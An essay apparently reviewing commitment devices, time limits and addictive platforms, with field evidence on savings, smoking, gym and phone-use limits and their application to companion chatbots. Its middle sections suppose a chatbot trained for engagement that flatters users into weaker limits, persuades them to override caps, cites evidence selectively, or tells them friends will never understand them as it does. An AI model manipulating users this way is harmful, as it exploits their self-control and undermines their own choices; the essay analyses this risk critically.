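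How competition affects this choice depends on whether people have time to spare. If someone has exactly two free hours a night and already spends both on the only companion app available, the company gains nothing by making the app more addictive. Once a second app arrives, each company can take time from the other by making its app a little more addictive. Both do so, and the user still spends an hour on each, but both apps are worse. If the user has plenty of free time, competition can instead reduce addictiveness. A single company will make its app more addictive until it is barely worth joining, but a user with two apps available can more easily refuse one. A 2021 draft of *Addictive Platforms* found that, in a market of fixed size, adding competitors beyond two reduces addictiveness but never eliminates it.

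This gives limits on use a second possible benefit. A cap on everyone's total time gives companies less reason to use addictive features to extend that time. A suitable cap removes the incentive entirely if there is only one platform, but if there are several, each can still take time from the others, so the cap can lower addictiveness but not eliminate it. Ichihashi and Kim mention that a regulator could instead cap the time on each platform separately. This would also remove the incentive to take time from other platforms, since no platform could gain from keeping people longer than its own cap.

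A single person's cap does not have this effect. Ichihashi and Kim consider a very large number of users who each choose their own limit. No user's choice affects how the companies design their products, so nobody in the model limits themselves, although all would gain if everyone did. In the present-bias example, a private cap still saves its owner 4 points a night, but the owner must keep to it while using a product that the company designed for everyone else.

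Chatbots may break the assumption that one user's limit doesn't affect the provider's behavior, because a provider can adapt the conversation to each user. If a block is impossible to get around, the provider gains nothing by persuading that user to stay, and may learn through testing to use a plain goodbye. If the block has an override, the provider will find through the same testing whatever gets this user to press it. So a personal limit might improve or worsen the way a chatbot treats its user, depending on whether the chatbot can still persuade the user to get around it.

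Caps are less useful when users are naive. In the 2021 draft, if time is scarce and users notice only half of a product's addictiveness, competing platforms make their products twice as addictive. Naivety can also cancel the benefit of a universal cap. People who don't expect to spend long on a platform think the cap won't affect them, so platforms don't have to become less addictive to get them to join.

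Platforms that earn only a fixed membership fee, rather than money from users' attention, have no incentive to make their services addictive, so they compete on price instead. This isn't always better for users, since a monopolist will charge them everything the service is worth to them. But when users can choose among several platforms, those who are sufficiently naive are better off with membership fees than with platforms that profit from their attention.

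### Good intentions and bad measurements

All of these companies knowingly profit from their customers' weakness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company can do similar harm while sincerely trying to make people happy. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

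In their model, a user goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. Each item may appeal to an impulsive "system 1", in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do. The company sees only how long people stay, and assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

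Suppose that, on average, the first ten items in a session are worth 1.5 points each and later items are worth nothing. In the time each item takes, the user could get 1 point from doing something else, so the ten items give a net gain of 5. If half of all items trigger system 1, the user stays for one unwanted item on average, and the gain falls to 4. If the company finds content that triggers system 1 80% of the time, the user stays for four unwanted items on average, and the gain falls to 1. Sessions have grown from 11 items to 14, so the company's engagement figures have improved. At 90%, the user would stay for nine unwanted items and have a net loss of 4. System 2 foresees this and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some people who delete their accounts were among the heaviest users. A company could raise engagement for months and then lose the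 people who seemed to like its product most.

Longer sessions can be a good sign. If the company had found better items, people would have stayed longer and been happier. Session length alone therefore doesn't show whether people are better off.

Limits are open to the same misreading. When a person presses "ignore" on a time limit, a well-meaning product team may conclude that they didn't want the limit, and make the button larger. People could try to show that they do want it by leaving promptly whenever the chatbot tempts them to stay. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes how this kind of behavior can escalate. People stop clicking on things so that an algorithm won't show them more, the company starts measuring how long they look instead, and people then change how they scroll. For a time limit, it would be simpler for the company to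 ask people on Sunday what they want.

### When the persuasion comes first

So far the provider has tried to persuade people when the hour runs out, but persuasion may take less effort before they have set a limit. Someone with a true β of 0.6 mentions on Sunday that they want to cut down. If the chatbot praises their willpower until their β̂ reaches 0.7, they will think a penalty of 0.5 is enough. If their β̂ reaches 0.8, they won't set a limit at all. Gambling venues have likewise discouraged customers from signing up for self-exclusion. One conversation on Sunday can weaken the limit for months, without the provider making Tuesday night any more tempting. The chatbot might also recommend a weak device, such as a gentle reminder. John notes that overconfidence about things other than self-control, such as income or attention, can also lead people to the wrong commitment, so a persuasive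 provider could target those beliefs too.

Persuasion can also change what a person wants on reflection. Suppose that over several weeks the chatbot convinces them that tired mornings matter less, and they now put the loss at 8 instead of 14. The extra hour is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, on Sunday as well as on Tuesday. Their old limit now blocks something they approve of all week, so it isn't clear that the limit still protects them.

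The usual arguments for siding with the earlier self don't settle this. Kőszegi admits that nothing in the present-bias model favours either self, and offers three reasons from outside the model for favouring the earlier one. The first is that the tempted self's preference is nearly always the exception. At almost any time before a given week, a smoker would want to smoke little during that week, and they want more only when the week arrives. But a person whose mind has changed will feel the same next Sunday and the Sunday after, so the preference of the self who set the limit may be the exception.

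Kőszegi's second reason is that, over a long enough period, restraining every self makes all of them better off. Tuesday's self would like to stay up tonight but would be glad if Wednesday's self went to bed. Someone who has been persuaded doesn't have that wish for Wednesday's self. The third reason is that giving in to temptation may simply be a mistake. The new view about tired mornings could also be a mistake, but someone would have to show that, and the fact that the view is newer isn't evidence either way.

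In *Comment on Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian*, Karine Nyborg makes the general point that deciding between one person's selves at different times requires a principle about whose interests matter most, just as it does when different people's interests conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That principle doesn't help here, because the provider has changed the reflective self.

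The earlier self's decision seems to deserve priority because it was made away from the temptation. Under present bias, the earlier self is usually also the calmer one, but with persuasion it may not be. Someone might set a limit in a panic after reading an alarming article, or because a company that sells blockers frightened them, and their later decision to relax it could be the more considered one.

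Two people might each limit themselves to an hour a night with a companion chatbot because they had heard that such chatbots make people lonelier. The chatbot shows one of them a careful study that found the opposite for people in their situation. It tells the other that their friends will never understand them as well as it does. Both now want two hours a night. A limit that neither can raise stops the first person from acting on what they have learned, but a limit that both can raise doesn't protect the second.

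Checking whether the chatbot told the truth would help to separate them, but it isn't enough. A system that a provider has trained to keep people talking might cite the one favourable study accurately and leave out five unfavourable ones, which would give the person a false picture of the evidence. So it also matters whether the person has heard the other side, and whether they still find the argument convincing when the chatbot isn't there to repeat it.

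This suggests that the earlier self is entitled to decide how the later self may change the rule, but not what the later self must conclude. A person could decide on Sunday that they may raise the limit only after a week without the chatbot and a conversation with someone who gains nothing from the decision. If the new view is right, they lose 2 points a night for seven nights, or 14 in all. If it is wrong and the week away reveals this, they avoid losing 4 points a night for as long as the mistake would have lasted. A permanent ban on raising the limit is harder to justify, because the person would have to assume that nothing they learn later could be a good enough reason to raise it.

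People will still believe some bad arguments after a week away from the chatbot. Temptation usually fades within days, but a false belief can last for years, especially if nobody they talk to knows enough to challenge it. The rule also has to allow for emergencies, when waiting a week could do more harm than the extra hour. And it works only if the person stays away from the chatbot, because otherwise the provider has another week to persuade them.

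## Field experiments where nobody works against the commitment

Economists have mostly tested commitment devices with banks, employers and gyms that had no reason to want the devices to fail. Under these conditions, the devices often change what people do on average. But many people who choose a device break their commitment, and it is not always clear why they chose it.

### Savings, cigarettes and the gym

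In 2006 the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported a trial with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some of its previous clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a savings goal they had chosen. By John's account, 28% of them opened one, and over a year the offer raised savings by 81% on average. But nothing in the account made clients add money, and John notes in a post for the World Bank that half of the 202 adopters never made another deposit after the first. Of the 62 who had chosen a savings goal, only six reached it within the year.

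In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harder commitment, also in the Philippines. A bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest. Clients could add money but not withdraw it for six months, after which they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got everything back, and the bank gave the others' money to charity. Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed up. By the end, the average client had staked about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

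A year after the start, the bank tested everyone again with a day or two's notice. By then it had returned or given away all the money, so nobody had money to gain by cheating or by stopping for just a few days. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. That is an improvement of about a third, which is large for an addiction this hard to quit. The ranges depend on how one counts people who refused the test or whom the bank couldn't find.

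However, 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The contracts also may not explain the whole improvement. In the largest wave of the trial, 49 of the 515 smokers offered a contract signed, and nine of those 49 passed the surprise test. Even if all nine passed because of the contract, they would account for less than 2 of the 3 percentage points between the offered group and the control group. The rest must be due to chance or to people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the contract may make quitting seem more feasible.

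Most clients also had a weekly visit from a bank employee who collected their deposits. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, it is unknown how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from the visits. The visits made the contract more popular: 12% signed up when the bank offered visits, compared with 4% when it didn't. A third group of smokers was offered only a soft device, a pocket card picturing the harm smoking does. Nearly all accepted the card, but fewer than half still knew where it was a year later, and the cards had no measurable effect on smoking.

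Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, tested whether commitment can preserve a change already begun. They recruited 1,000 employees of a large American company and paid some of them $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week over four weeks. Attendance doubled. About half of the paid group could then stake their own money on a pledge not to go more than 14 days without a visit over the next eight weeks. The others received a nearly identical email that urged them to stick to the same goal but didn't mention money.

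Only 12% signed the contract. Among employees who got just the encouragement, a quarter of the extra exercise lasted through the first month and almost none through the second. The group with the contract option kept half of it for both months and was still exercising more than the control group a year later. In the version published in 2015, Royer and colleagues could still detect the effect after several years. This group happened to respond slightly more to the payments before the contracts were offered, which accounts for some of the difference, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. They also estimated that at least 70% of the increase during the paid month was new exercise rather than exercise moved from other gyms.

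By John's count, 63% of those who signed kept the pledge, though it required only one visit a fortnight. Surprisingly, employees who already exercised regularly were about as likely to sign as everyone else. Royer and colleagues suggested that a contract may spare people the effort of using willpower, much as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation. A later experiment, by a team that included all three of them, raised the possibility that some people sign contracts for no good reason.

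### Higher savings and broken contracts

John's savings experiment, also in the Philippines, began with 913 people in low-income areas. Bank marketers offered everyone they could reach a free ordinary account and help planning to save for a specific expense, such as school fees or house repairs. They then offered a random half of the sample an account that made the plan binding. Clients promised to make fixed deposits, usually weekly, and chose their own penalty of at least 150 or 250 pesos. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave the penalty to charity.

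Of the people who received the offer, 27% accepted. By the date when they needed the money, on average about four months later, people who had received the offer had saved 429 pesos more than the control group, whose savings had grown by only 27 pesos. Another quarter of the sample could choose an account that only blocked withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. More people accepted this account (42%), but it raised savings by only 148 pesos.

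However, 55% of the clients with binding plans defaulted, and most lost about a day's wage. Most clients either completed their plans, as 51 did, or never made a deposit after the first, as was the case for 35 of the 63 defaulters. For 31 of them, the penalty took everything they had deposited.

Emergencies don't explain most of the defaults well. They would have spread the defaults over the months of saving, but 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, and emergencies struck fewer than 3% of people in a typical week. John suspects that the penalties, which four in five clients had set at the minimum, were too weak. Clients with less say over household spending defaulted more often, perhaps because they discovered only after signing that setting money aside every week caused arguments at home.

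Whether the account did more good than harm depends on how one weighs the clients who succeeded against those who defaulted. The defaulters paid 11,370 pesos in penalties, or 223 pesos for each successful client, which is about 8% of the average successful client's goal. If reaching the goal was worth more than that to the successful clients, they could have compensated the defaulters and still come out ahead. But nobody asked them to, so the defaulters bore the loss.

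John also gathered follow-through figures from other studies. The results vary widely, but it is common for fewer than half of adopters to succeed.

| Commitment | Take-up | Adopters who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on one's own weight loss | Not known, as the study covered only adopters | 20% |
| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | About 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Promise to put a future tax refund into a locked account | 37% | 43% |
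| Payments that depend on passing an alcohol test | 49% when free, 32% when choosing them meant giving up money | 63% |
| Daily output targets for data-entry workers, with lower pay for missing them | 36% | 97% |

The data-entry workers are the exception. In *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, a commentary for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, Branch and Mosenkis suggest that these workers used the targets to hold themselves to a minimum and keep from going home early, rather than to do more than usual.

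### Signing up to exercise more and less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered commitment contracts to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer never pays more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself to go. It was chosen by 64% of members when the target was eight visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

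The researchers also offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited 11 times or fewer. Between 27% and 34% of members chose the contract to go less, depending on the threshold. About half of those who chose a contract to go more also chose the one to go less at the same threshold. People who chose one contract were more likely than others to choose the other, even though the two can't both be a remedy for weak self-control.

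Members who expected to visit often thought they were more likely to fulfil the contract for more visits and less likely to fulfil the one for fewer, so they had not simply misread the question. Members also took contracts that would make a difference to them, since people who expected to exceed the limit by several visits were nearly as willing as others to accept the contract for fewer visits. Carrera and colleagues think some members misjudged what a complicated offer was worth, while others liked saying yes or assumed that whoever made the offer had something useful in mind.

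Random mistakes like these inflate take-up when few people want a contract. Suppose 5% of people want one, and one person in ten chooses the opposite of what they want. Then 14% will sign, 4.5% who want the contract and 9.5% who don't, so about two thirds of the signatures are mistakes. Of the 33 studies of take-up that Carrera and colleagues counted, only 17 mentioned confusion, pressure to please the experimenter or similar problems.

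On average, members predicted that they would make 11.5 visits over the four weeks without any payment, but those who received none made 7.2. The researchers showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This made their predictions more realistic but, unexpectedly, also made them less likely to take the contracts to visit more often.

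If people chose commitment because they knew their weaknesses, this information should have increased demand. But someone who realizes they will probably manage eight visits can also see that a contract for 12 is likely to lose them $80. Similarly, John found that among clients whose choices showed present bias, those who said they would be more tempted to use restaurant vouchers too early were less likely to open the binding account.

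The members who turned down contracts may still have wanted to change. Carrera and colleagues measured that desire by asking what people would give up for a small payment per visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar a visit at about $8. If they value it at $10, the other $2 presumably reflects how much they want to be motivated to go more often. By this measure, members valued each extra visit they would make in the future at $1.78 on average. The information about past attendance raised this value but made the contracts less popular. The value was also almost unrelated to whether a member signed a contract.

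Take-up is therefore a poor measure of self-knowledge. People may sign by mistake or out of optimism, and those who decline may understand themselves very well. If a quarter of a chatbot's users switched on a nightly usage cap, that would not show that a quarter of them had recognized a problem.

The gym contracts changed behaviour. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it raised visits by 3.5 among members who had wanted it and by 4.0 among members who had not. So wanting the contract did not mean it would work better for that person. Of the members who had wanted it, 35% still missed the target.

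To judge whether the signers were better off, Carrera and colleagues fitted a model of present bias to members' predictions, visits and valuations. They estimated an average β of 0.55 and a β̂ of 0.84, so members recognized only about a third of their present bias. The model implies that, by the standard of the earlier self, taking the 12-visit contract cost a member $18.69 on average, because the lost payments and the effort of the extra visits outweighed the health benefits. Society as a whole still gained a little, because the forfeited money is not destroyed.

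Paying every member $1.90 a visit would have raised average attendance as much as the contract did and done more good. The payment gives everyone a small incentive each day, whereas the contract affects only those who sign it, and their incentive is strongest as the deadline approaches.

### The case for offering commitments anyway

Defenders of commitment devices can point out that people who miss a target may still benefit. Giné and colleagues note that failed attempts to quit smoking make eventual success more likely, and that several clients who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes. Clients who failed had also made an average of seven deposits, compared with 21 for those who succeeded, so they had less to lose. (Karlan disclosed that he was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman that he was on its research advisory board.) This defence applies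 to a smoker who cut down, but not to the savers in John's trial who paid a penalty and had nothing left in the account.

Carrera and colleagues accept that other contracts may do better than theirs. The members in their study risked only the $80 that the researchers had provided, and people may think harder when more is at stake. Experience may also help, since workers' choices of contract in the data-entry trial became linked to signs of present bias only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly.

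Soft commitments avoid most of the harm, but John expects them to do less good too, and the results for the smokers' picture cards fit that expectation. Avoiding harm is a good reason to let people use soft commitments, but it isn't evidence that they work.

Designers might be able to match people with devices that suit them, but Branch and Mosenkis see a problem with both obvious methods. Higher minimum penalties would hurt those who default anyway. Turning away people who seem likely to fail would require the designer to know them better than they know themselves. They also suggest using commitments to maintain good behaviour rather than to improve it. The data-entry targets worked this way, and so did the gym pledge, which followed a month of paid visits. A chatbot cap might therefore be better at stopping one hour a night from growing into two than at cutting three hours to thirty minutes.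 But many people probably won't look for a cap until they have reached three hours.

A short first contract with little at stake would let people find out whether the device works for them. When clients in John's experiment could apply for a second savings plan, 65% of those who had succeeded with the first applied, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. With a chatbot, though, a trial month is informative only if the provider doesn't change its tactics afterwards.

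### A bank with nothing to gain

John took care to avoid a conflict of interest. The penalties went to charity because many people in the area distrusted banks, and a bank that kept the money would have looked as if it wanted its clients to fail. The marketers earned a small commission, but they worked from a script and encouraged modest plans. Clients had a week to reconsider before paying anything, and 45 of the 159 who signed up for the binding plan never made the opening deposit. In the workplace trial, the gym staff didn't know which employees were taking part.

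Tobacco companies lost a customer whenever a smoker in the Philippine trial quit. But they couldn't tell which smokers had signed a contract, change the cigarettes in response, or talk to the smokers when a craving came. The weekly visitor was a bank employee collecting the next deposit. Two thirds of the signers failed even with that help, and the trial doesn't show how many would have failed if the visitor had been selling cigarettes.

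## Field experiments on limits for phones and social media

Social media feeds are an intermediate case between cigarettes and chatbots. Companies can tune a feed to hold attention, but it can't reply to a user who has decided to leave. *SwitchTube* cites research in which people who tried to resist watching television or checking social media failed 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking or drinking.

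### What people did with their own limits

The most detailed evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In the spring of 2020, the researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 of their 333 minutes of daily phone time. The results cover the 1,933 people who stayed to the end.

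The experiment ran in three-week periods. After the first period, a random 60% of participants could set a daily limit on any app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Each person with limits had been randomly assigned one of five versions. One version let them get more time immediately, three made them wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it, and the last didn't allow it at all. In every version, people could also switch the limits off for good, and about 4% did.

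Participants earned nothing by setting a limit, but the surveys walked them through the process and encouraged them to choose limits that matched the use they considered ideal. At some point 89% set a limit tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks, which began three weeks after the last survey. Smaller shares of the Philippine smokers (11%) and John's savers (27%) accepted their contracts, but a phone limit is free and breaking it doesn't cost a day's wage.

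Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps 22 minutes a day less than people who couldn't, a fall of 16%. The effect weakened only slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving money. They carried out the choices of a few random participants to give everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% more than $10.

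Participants seem unlikely to have set these limits by mistake or to please the experimenter, two possible explanations that Carrera and colleagues' gym study raised for why people sign up. They kept their limits for weeks, and those who set the tightest limits tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Unlike the gym contract, which worked no better for members who had wanted it, the phone limits did more for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to restrict their use. Their survey answers about addiction and well-being improved two to three times as much as other people's.

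### Where the time went

If people had kept to their limits, their use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. The actual fall was well under half of that, mainly because people asked for extensions.

Participants shifted about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved to other apps on the same phone, on which they were less likely to have set limits. They also estimated that they used the six apps about 4 minutes a day more on other devices, though this increase is barely distinguishable from chance. If that estimate is right, only about 6 minutes of the saving remain. Switching to a podcast may still be a success for someone who only wanted to use Facebook less.

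Paying people had a different effect. The experiment offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps during one three-week period, up to $150. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They did not measurably shift to other apps, and they reported using the six apps less on other devices too. Allcott and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps a limit interrupts people who are already holding the phone and want something to do, whereas a payment gives them a reason not to pick it up.

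Limiting phone use can also change how much time people spend on other activities. In a field experiment by Lusher and co-authors, students who used Pocket Points, a phone app for self-commitment, seem to have got better grades, but they spent less time studying outside the classroom.

Both the limits and the payments reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it longer than intended. Both had small effects on general well-being. The payments raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. The main argument for the limits is therefore that they help people spend their time as they wish, since there is little evidence that the limits made them happier.

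### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured effect of the limits. They reach this estimate in three steps.

The first step is to work out how strongly people respond to a price. An offer of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar of the hourly rate.

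The second step uses the limits. In the first three weeks, they reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have done. Allcott and colleagues take this as the strength of the temptation, meaning the extra pull that people feel in the moment and would not have endorsed in advance. (Their model adds a fixed amount to the value of using the apps now instead of applying β to later payoffs, but the predictions are similar.)

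The third step adds habit. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had received them used the six apps 19 minutes a day less than others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. From this, Allcott and colleagues calculate that an extra minute a day in one period leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after. Over time this adds up to about half a minute. That half minute also strengthens the habit, adding another quarter of a minute, and so on, so each minute that temptation adds directly becomes almost two. The 24.3 minutes therefore grow to about 48, or 31% of 153.

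The third step is the weakest. If habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point this out and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The 31% figure may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which they can't have done if people kept asking for extensions. Estimates of the temptation from other methods range from about $1 to $3 an hour.

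Self-control problems also affect some people much more than others. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The loss per person is modest, at $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would pay to keep the limits. Across all American social media users, the loss comes to about $20.3 billion a year. But the brief also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it.

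Participants predicted their own app use fairly accurately. People with neither limits nor payments used the apps 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of about 4%. In the model, this means that they overlooked about a quarter of their temptation, whereas the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study overlooked about two thirds of their present bias. Each survey helped the phone users by showing them their recent average before asking for a prediction and by offering a reward for accuracy. Chatbot users who have never seen their average use may predict it less accurately.

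### Misjudging the need for a limit

Hoong found a similar pattern in an earlier, smaller experiment with soft limits. The trial's registry entry, *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, describes a six-week study of 629 people, some of whom were encouraged to limit their use of their phones, Facebook and Instagram. Participants persistently underestimated their time on social media and used their phones and Facebook much more than they said they ideally would. They were willing to set limits without any reward, and adopting them reduced phone use.

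Someone who underestimates their use may still overestimate how much help they need, for instance if they resist temptation better than they expect. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, tested for both errors in an online experiment with participants in the United States. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters for 15 minutes, earning 50 cents per correct row. They then repeated the task with YouTube videos that started playing between rows and more videos available below each row. Before this second round, they could bid up to $1 to have the videos removed. A lottery granted few of the requests, so 94% of participants faced the videos, including most of those who had tried to avoid them.

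About 40% of participants bid something. Of those who then faced the videos, 48% had bid too little and 19% too much, judged by the earnings they lost as a result. When Ek and Samahita also counted the effort of resisting, the shares were 24% and 17%. The total loss from bidding too little was nearly five times the total loss from bidding too much, not counting the effort of resisting. Scores can differ between two 15-minute rounds for many reasons, so some participants in both groups probably just had a good or bad round.

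The people who bid too much had overestimated how much the videos would hurt their work, so they would have wasted money on a limit. This is a reason to let people refuse a limit, even if more of them underestimate the harm.

### Asking at the wrong moment

People's judgement of how much help they need also changes over time. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites such as Facebook by putting easy, medium or hard obstacles in their way. An easy obstacle might show a timer, a medium one might hide the news feed until the user asks for it, and a hard one might close the tab when a countdown ends. In a test that varied the obstacle at random from visit to visit, harder obstacles led to shorter visits. The median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no obstacle, 185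 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

Users tended to start with hard obstacles and drift towards easier ones. More than half eventually chose to have no obstacles but kept HabitLab installed. In a later study, users could save their choice for an hour, a day or a week. They most often chose no obstacle, and most often asked HabitLab to prompt them again on the very next visit. People repeatedly made these two choices together.

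Kovacs and colleagues conclude that users stay optimistic about a change that never happens, as people who underestimate their own present bias (β̂ > β) would. Another possible explanation is that answering the question takes only a moment, so even people who expect to decline may want to keep the option open.

More than half of HabitLab's users dropped every obstacle, while 78% of the people in Allcott and colleagues' limit group kept their limits. One might expect the opposite, because HabitLab's users had found the tool themselves and the limit group had answered an unrelated ad. Timing may explain part of the difference. HabitLab had people choose how much help they wanted just as they arrived at a site they were trying to avoid. Phone Dashboard let its users loosen a limit only from the next day onwards, so they had to decide before the temptation arrived, like deciding on Sunday rather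 than Tuesday night in the chatbot example.

The two groups differed in other ways too. Allcott and colleagues paid participants $25 for completing the surveys and keeping Phone Dashboard installed, and the limits were available for only 12 weeks. Many of these participants might also have drifted if the experiment had lasted a year without payment.

### Too weak or too strict

*SwitchTube*, first presented in 2023, describes finding the right strictness as a universal challenge for tools of this kind. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they also frustrate people, who may then abandon them. Suppose a strict limit saves 40 minutes a day but only three in ten people keep it, while a milder one saves 20 minutes and eight in ten keep it. On average, the strict limit saves 12 minutes a day for each person who tries it, and the milder one saves 16.

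Some of the frustration arises because limits block things people want. In a survey of 606 American YouTube users for *SwitchTube*, about half were trying to change how they used the site or planned to do so within a month. Only about a third of their goals concerned how much they watched, while about half concerned what they watched, such as fewer comedy clips and more educational videos. A time limit restricts the videos people want to watch more of as well as those they want to watch less of.

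The researchers built an app with a Focus Mode, which opens with a search box, and an Explore Mode, which opens with recommendations. Forty-six people used each mode for a week and spent another week with a version that let them switch between the two. They felt more satisfied and more in control with the switchable version, and it fitted their goals better. But a week with each version is too short to show whether they would eventually have kept the app in Explore Mode, much as HabitLab's users ended up with no obstacles.

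Full blocks seem to work when someone else imposes them. Ek and Samahita describe an experiment in which Marotta and Acquisti required some participants to use an app that blocks certain social media sites and only offered it to others. Productivity and earnings rose among those required to use the app. Only a minority of those offered it used it, and there was no measurable effect in that group. In an earlier study by Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists, people deactivated their Facebook accounts for four weeks. They spent an hour a day less on Facebook, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as with the later payments. Neither result shows how many people would choose a full block for themselves and keep it.

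A waiting period is one possible compromise. Allcott and colleagues explain in the 2026 brief that even a short delay can help if temptation fades quickly. A person who has to wait for more time is deciding about the near future, when the temptation is weaker, but can still continue if they have a good reason. Comparing the five versions of Phone Dashboard tests this idea directly, but the comparison was still unpublished when the brief appeared in June 2026.

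### One more minute

How long the wait should be depends on how long temptation lasts. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, estimated this from a soap-like drama of 80 one-minute episodes on a popular short-drama app. The first nine episodes are free, and viewers pay for the rest with tokens sold in packages. The smallest package costs $4.99 and covers about eight episodes, while a $29.99 package usually covers all the rest.

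Someone who expects to finish the series should buy the large package, so buying the small one suggests a plan to stop soon. This implies that paying viewers intended to watch 28 minutes on average, but they watched 51. According to the abstract of a newer version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), they watched 82.1% more than they intended.

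A cautious viewer might also buy a small package to find out whether the series is any good. In a later presentation of *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) checked this by calculating how much money people who bought the $4.99 package would have saved or lost by buying the $9.99 one instead. Before episode 40, they would have lost money on average, so buying the small package was reasonable. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they already knew the series well, they would have saved between $0.20 and $2.62. That is better evidence of a self-control problem, but it rests on only about 250 purchases.

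Bao argues that short episodes make the problem worse. Suppose watching a one-minute clip is 1 point worse than whatever else the viewer could be doing, but temptation adds 1.5 points to each of the next two minutes. The next two clips then seem worth 0.5 points each and the third seems worth −1, so the viewer plans to watch two and stop. But after the first clip, the third falls within the next two minutes and also seems worth 0.5. The same thing happens after every clip, so the viewer watches them all. A four-minute clip would seem worth −4 + 3 = −1, so the viewer wouldn't start.

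In the newer version, temptation extends over the next 11.2 minutes on average. The estimate was 6.6 minutes in the 2025 draft, so it is sensitive to how Bao models the data. If 11 minutes is about right, a two-minute wait before lifting a limit will often be too short, and a 20-minute wait will usually be long enough. The problem could be worse with a chatbot, since reading one more message takes only seconds. A chatbot could also send another message during the wait.

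Bao also simulated how changes to the app would affect users and the platform. Without any change, the average user loses $0.25 on the series.

| Change | Average gain per user | Change in profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the $4.99 package | $0.46 | −$1.31 |
| Default time limit that takes 10 cents' worth of effort to switch off | $0.09 | −$0.78 |
| Default time limit that takes 50 cents' worth of effort to switch off | $0.31 | −$1.45 |
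| One-minute break before each token purchase | $0.05 | −$0.23 |
| Five-minute break before each token purchase | $0.18 | −$0.71 |

In the 2025 draft, Bao also simulated longer episodes. Combining the one-minute episodes into seven-minute ones raised the average user's benefit by 9 cents.

Making the default limit slightly harder to switch off greatly increases the share of users who keep it. When switching it off takes 10 cents' worth of effort, 77% of users keep it, and at 50 cents' worth 99% do. These estimates come from a model whose users are entirely naive, so they are only rough guides. A platform is unlikely to make such changes voluntarily, because in every case it loses more in profit than its users gain.

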